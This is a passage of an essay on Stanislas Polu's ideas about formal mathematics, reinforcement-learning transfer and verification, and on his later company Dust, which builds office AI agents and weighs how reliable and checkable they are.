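The average overstates the gain in other reasoning. About two-thirds of that gain comes from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Imitation raised that score just as much, so the untrained model may only have failed to give its answers in the expected form. Without the planning test, reinforcement learning raised the average by 9.5 points, from 36.6 to 46.2, and imitation raised it by less than one. The individual gains from reinforcement learning were 15 points on graduate-level science questions, 11 on programming and under 3 on a medical exam. The training did transfer to other subjects, most strongly to those close to mathematics.

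Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes the model less. The model trained this way stayed closer to the original in its choice of words and in its internal activity on mathematics problems. On the tasks that needed little reasoning, however, the two methods' scores were more than 30 points apart, although the average shift in internal activity was almost the same (36.9 and 38.2). The size of the shift therefore explains little of the difference in scores.

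The controlled experiment also had no copy trained by reinforcement learning on another subject, so it cannot show that mathematics is an especially good subject to train on. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six subjects, all with verifiable rewards. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but they needed direct training on logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables to improve at those. Cheng and colleagues connect this difference to pre-training, which had already covered the first three subjects heavily. On that view, reinforcement learning on one subject mostly helps a model use what it learned about others in pre-training, and mathematics is a convenient subject for that training.

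Neither team used formal proofs, so their results don't test Polu's original premise about theorem proving. They do support a weaker version, that practice on problems with checkable answers improves some other kinds of reasoning.

### Tasks that no program can check

One objection is that most work has no answer key. This limitation showed in OpenAI's own tests of the first o1 model, where people preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in some language tasks. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

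Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, drew a more alarming conclusion from the same proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at building AI. Yudkowsky and Williams could both be right, since a wedding can't be definitely tested, but they disagree about how much testable tasks matter.

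Even mathematics is only partly testable, because a checker can confirm a proof but not that a new definition or theory was worth having. Patel, a podcaster, titled one part of an interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson "The verification loop on conceptual breakthroughs can be a century long".

The 2025 gold medals partly answer the objection, because OpenAI's model had learned to write proofs that no program could simply mark right or wrong. DeepSeek later published one way to do this, used for DeepSeekMath-V2, in which one model learns to grade written proofs and its grades serve as rewards for training another model to write proofs. Such a grader could in principle judge a legal brief too. But it can be fooled, and experts agree more readily on whether a proof is valid than on whether a brief is persuasive.

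Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, reply that informal training will reach its limits even within mathematics. They argue that it works where there are many worked solutions to learn from and final answers to match. Research mathematics has few worked solutions, and its results are proofs, which can't be checked against an answer key. A formal system can give feedback on any statement written in its language, and it rejects errors that sound convincing. They therefore call formal reasoning indispensable for taking AI in mathematics to the next level. This claim is narrower than Polu's because it covers mathematics and related work such as software verification, not reasoning in general.

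Polu's case looks weaker as a claim about training since general models won gold with ordinary proofs, but it looks stronger as a claim about trust. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, produced without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Informal judgement can evidently expose errors fast, but no reader could have vouched for Alpöge's 250,000-page proof, which Lean's users certified in a day.

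## Why Polu moved from proofs to agents

Polu left OpenAI in September 2022 and began building what became Dust, a company whose software lets customers create AI agents for office work. An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes actions to carry out a task, such as searching a company's files and drafting a reply to a customer. Polu has explained the move in several interviews, all given after he had a product to sell, so he may have made the story neater in hindsight.

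### Reasons for leaving

Polu moved partly because he found research hard and its rewards brief. He told Latent Space that he would dig for weeks, find something, get excited "for 12 seconds" and then decide it was obvious. He enjoyed his time at OpenAI and called it the PhD he had always wanted, but had no particular ambition to make a career of research. Money doesn't seem to have been the motive. Summify's *The Model-Agnostic AI Platform Betting That No Single Lab Will Win*, a machine-made summary of a later interview, reports that he gave up stock options at one point worth more than all of Dust.

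Polu's move was prompted by GPT-4, which he used inside OpenAI months before the public could. He told Sequoia Capital that it was "crazy useful" and that nobody outside knew about it. OpenAI was already selling access to a somewhat weaker model but earning very little from it. Polu concluded that the models were good enough to be valuable, but people lacked products that put them to use.

Polu's own project looked slow by comparison. He had come to suspect that an artificial mathematician would be hard to build with the technology of the time, and he saw ahead "not a dead end, but a very long slow path".

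He also had a motive that he admits contradicts the others. He doubted that current models could become mathematicians, yet he worried that their successors might make founders obsolete. If AI was going to reach general intelligence soon, this was the "last train leaving the station" for anyone who wanted to start a company, because machines would start the later ones. Both views favored starting a company at once, since there was plenty to build with existing models even if progress was slow, and fast progress would leave no time to wait.

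Polu gave these reasons without retracting his argument about mathematics. His remark about a slow path comes closest to a retraction, but it concerns how long the work would take. He told Sequoia Capital that he was still "extremely bullish" on formal mathematics and expected its perfect verification to "unlock something at some point". He was too pessimistic about the pace, since AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard less than two years after he left.

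GPT-4 raises a difficulty, which Polu doesn't mention, for the stronger thesis Hubert remembered, that mathematics was the door to everything else. The model had become useful for everyday work mainly by learning from ordinary text, without starting from formal proof. Polu's decision to build on it suggests that by 2022 he no longer thought progress elsewhere had to wait for mathematics.

### From developer tool to office agents

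Dust began as a tool for programmers. Polu had learned from research that designing a workflow around a language model takes about a dozen examples, because instructions based on only one will suit that example and fail on others. But a workflow with several steps, run on a dozen examples at once, prints a jumble of text, so Dust displayed each of the model's outputs separately for the programmer to inspect. Checking a workflow this way was a small-scale version of testing a prover on theorems it hasn't seen, except that the programmer had to judge the results by eye. Polu cheerfully concedes that a rival tool, LangChain, beat Dust soundly.

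Polu and Hubert founded the company in February 2023, according to The Next Web's *Dust raises $40M to push enterprise AI past the single-player era*. Their next product was XP1, a browser extension. It ran on a small model much weaker than the GPT-4 Polu had seen, so they designed it for tasks the model could handle, like summarising a newspaper article or extracting data from a LinkedIn page.

Dust's current product is a platform where employees build their own agents by writing instructions in plain English and choosing which tools and company data the agents can use. Dust maintains the connections to services such as Slack, Notion and GitHub. It lets customers choose between models from several laboratories and trains none itself. The founders' motto was "No GPUs before PMF", meaning they would not pay for hardware to train models until they had found a product that people wanted. This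 was a sharp change for Polu, whose provers had needed so much computing power.

In May 2026 Dust reported 300,000 agents and 51,000 monthly users at more than 3,000 organisations (press release, *Dust raises $40M to make AI multiplayer inside the enterprise*, Venture Capital Access Online, 2026). That is almost six agents per monthly user, so many of the agents may see little use.

Polu kept the first agents simple. In 2023 a program called AutoGPT had popularised the idea of giving a model a broad goal and letting it plan every step. Polu found this exciting, but told Latent Space in 2024 that models weren't ready and that such an agent "just gets lost". A model made mistakes when it had vague instructions and 16 tools to choose from, but had little to decide when the instructions specified which page to open, which search to run and what format to return the result in.

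He planned to get these scripted agents working well and then build "meta agents" that could call them as tools. He thought this hierarchy would deliver almost everything AutoGPT had promised. Dust had not tried it yet.

### The weekly meeting

Polu's example was Dust's own weekly meeting, for which the staff needed a table of technical incidents and newly released features, and charts of the company's finances and progress. One assistant read a week of messages from a Slack channel and produced the table. Polu called this assistant "trivially simple" and said it worked perfectly. Other assistants drew the charts. He wanted another assistant to run all of these and assemble the finished page without anyone writing a prompt, which would save an hour of company time each week.

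By June 2026 Dust had an agent that did this, as Polu explained in MLOps Community's *Agents & the $40M Bet on Multiplayer AI* (2026), a long interview. It works in a "pod", a shared workspace where people and agents hold separate conversations but can exchange files. For a meeting on Tuesday, it works like this:

1. On Monday morning somebody starts the agent, which creates a pod and opens a conversation about each slide with the person responsible for it.
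2. The agent drafts the slides, taking revenue and customer numbers from one system and product news from another.
3. It asks each person what they want to add or highlight, and they revise the slide together.
4. Around noon on Tuesday it checks on progress and chases anyone who hasn't finished.
5. Two hours before the meeting it merges the slides into one presentation.

Polu says the process now runs "mostly on auto mode", though people do more than in his 2024 sketch, where the assistants were to do everything. The agent now does the coordination that a colleague used to do by building slides and chasing everyone else, while a person still decides what matters on each slide. Polu expects more work to be organised by an agent and steered by several people, because a task that takes a week nearly always involves several teams, while one that takes half a day usually belongs to one person.

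### Work without a proof checker

The weekly meeting has a similar structure to a proof, though Polu doesn't make this comparison. GPT-f split a goal into smaller goals, and the meeting agent splits a presentation into slides. Proofs of the smaller goals always combine into a proof of the original, but ten good slides can still make a bad presentation. Two slides might rely on different ways of counting customers, or all ten might leave out the problem the team most needs to discuss.

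A checker also makes an unreliable model useful. Suppose a prover succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. In 64 attempts, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one proof, which the checker will identify. An agent that writes a good report 5% of the time isn't useful, because somebody would have to read 64 drafts to find about three good ones. An office agent has to be right nearly every time, which gets harder as the work gets longer. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Polu's decision to start with short, scripted tasks makes sense given these numbers.

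A finished proof also contains everything you need to check it, so you can forget how the prover found it. Polu observes that people share what an agent produced and keep the messy conversation to themselves. But if a slide gives a revenue figure, nobody can tell from the slide alone whether the agent took it from the right source.

Polu acknowledged that an agent's work is hard to judge. He told Latent Space that even people who read a full conversation often can't tell whether it went well, because they don't know whether the user left happy or gave up. Agents that act on live business systems are even harder to improve, since Dust can't simulate those systems for the agents to practise on. His solution was to get users to give feedback, so that whoever built the agent can revise its instructions. He also hoped that models could help evaluate the conversations. When an action could do harm,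 such as sending an email, an administrator can require a person to approve it first.

Hubert answered that much office work doesn't need perfection. He told Sequoia Capital that users who do well with AI accept that it will sometimes be wrong, because they want a draft that saves them time. This is reasonable when somebody will read the draft anyway. One of his customers was expanding into a new country and used assistants to compare websites with incorporation documents in a language its staff didn't know. The customer estimated that this saved more than 600 hours a month. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, though, and staff who can't read the documents would have trouble catching mistakes.

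In 2026 Polu described how agents might eventually become reliable enough that people stop checking their work. His example was filling in customer records, a dull task that hardly needs the best model available. He would still use the best model because it might add another "nine" of reliability, going from 99% to 99.9%, for example. With each extra nine, people might go from checking every record to checking once a week, and then stop checking altogether. But establishing that an agent is 99.9% reliable requires someone to find and count its mistakes over a long enough period.

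The lack of a checker also affects training. Tech.eu's *Dust raises $40M Series B to build the “multiplayer” operating system* (2026) reports that Dust plans to build agents that improve automatically as people use them. Polu's provers learned from a checker, but Dust's agents will need another signal. The obvious source is Dust's users, so his company depends on the human judgement that formal mathematics had let him avoid.

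### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Some of Polu's judgements from 2024 were soon out of date. He told Sequoia Capital that the reasoning abilities of models had been "pretty flat" for two years, and on the podcast High Agency he suggested that capabilities in general might have reached a plateau. He had earlier predicted a major breakthrough in reasoning for 2024 but had come to doubt it. OpenAI released o1 later that year, so his earlier prediction proved more accurate. According to Summify, he has since admitted he was wrong about when progress would level off.

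His caution about open-ended agents lasted a little longer. Dust's early agents relied on software that picked out a few relevant passages for the model, because models could read only a little text at a time. Polu told MLOps Community that the best way to search company data now is to give an agent the tools that employees use and let it explore. This method is slower but much simpler to build, and it gives the agent the kind of freedom he had thought unworkable in 2024. He still called models "jagged", superhuman at one task and hopeless at a slightly different one, and he put the longest tasks they could handle at about half a day, mostly in programming.

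He was also wrong about costs. Dust used to charge a flat price because he expected models to get cheaper. After they improved sharply at the end of 2025, the flat price became unsustainable, and Dust switched to charging by use. In 2024 he thought that if progress stalled, models would soon become a cheap commodity that any company could train for itself. By 2026 he thought demand for running them was high enough to keep prices up even if no better model appeared. He now tries to plan only three to six months ahead, because of what he calls "the fog of AI".

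In the same interview, Polu discussed what would happen if hundreds of agents worked on one company's software at once, which he thought was a long way off. Three months later, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations. But Polu was talking about ordinary businesses, where people would have to review the work of hundreds of agents, and he may still be right about those businesses.
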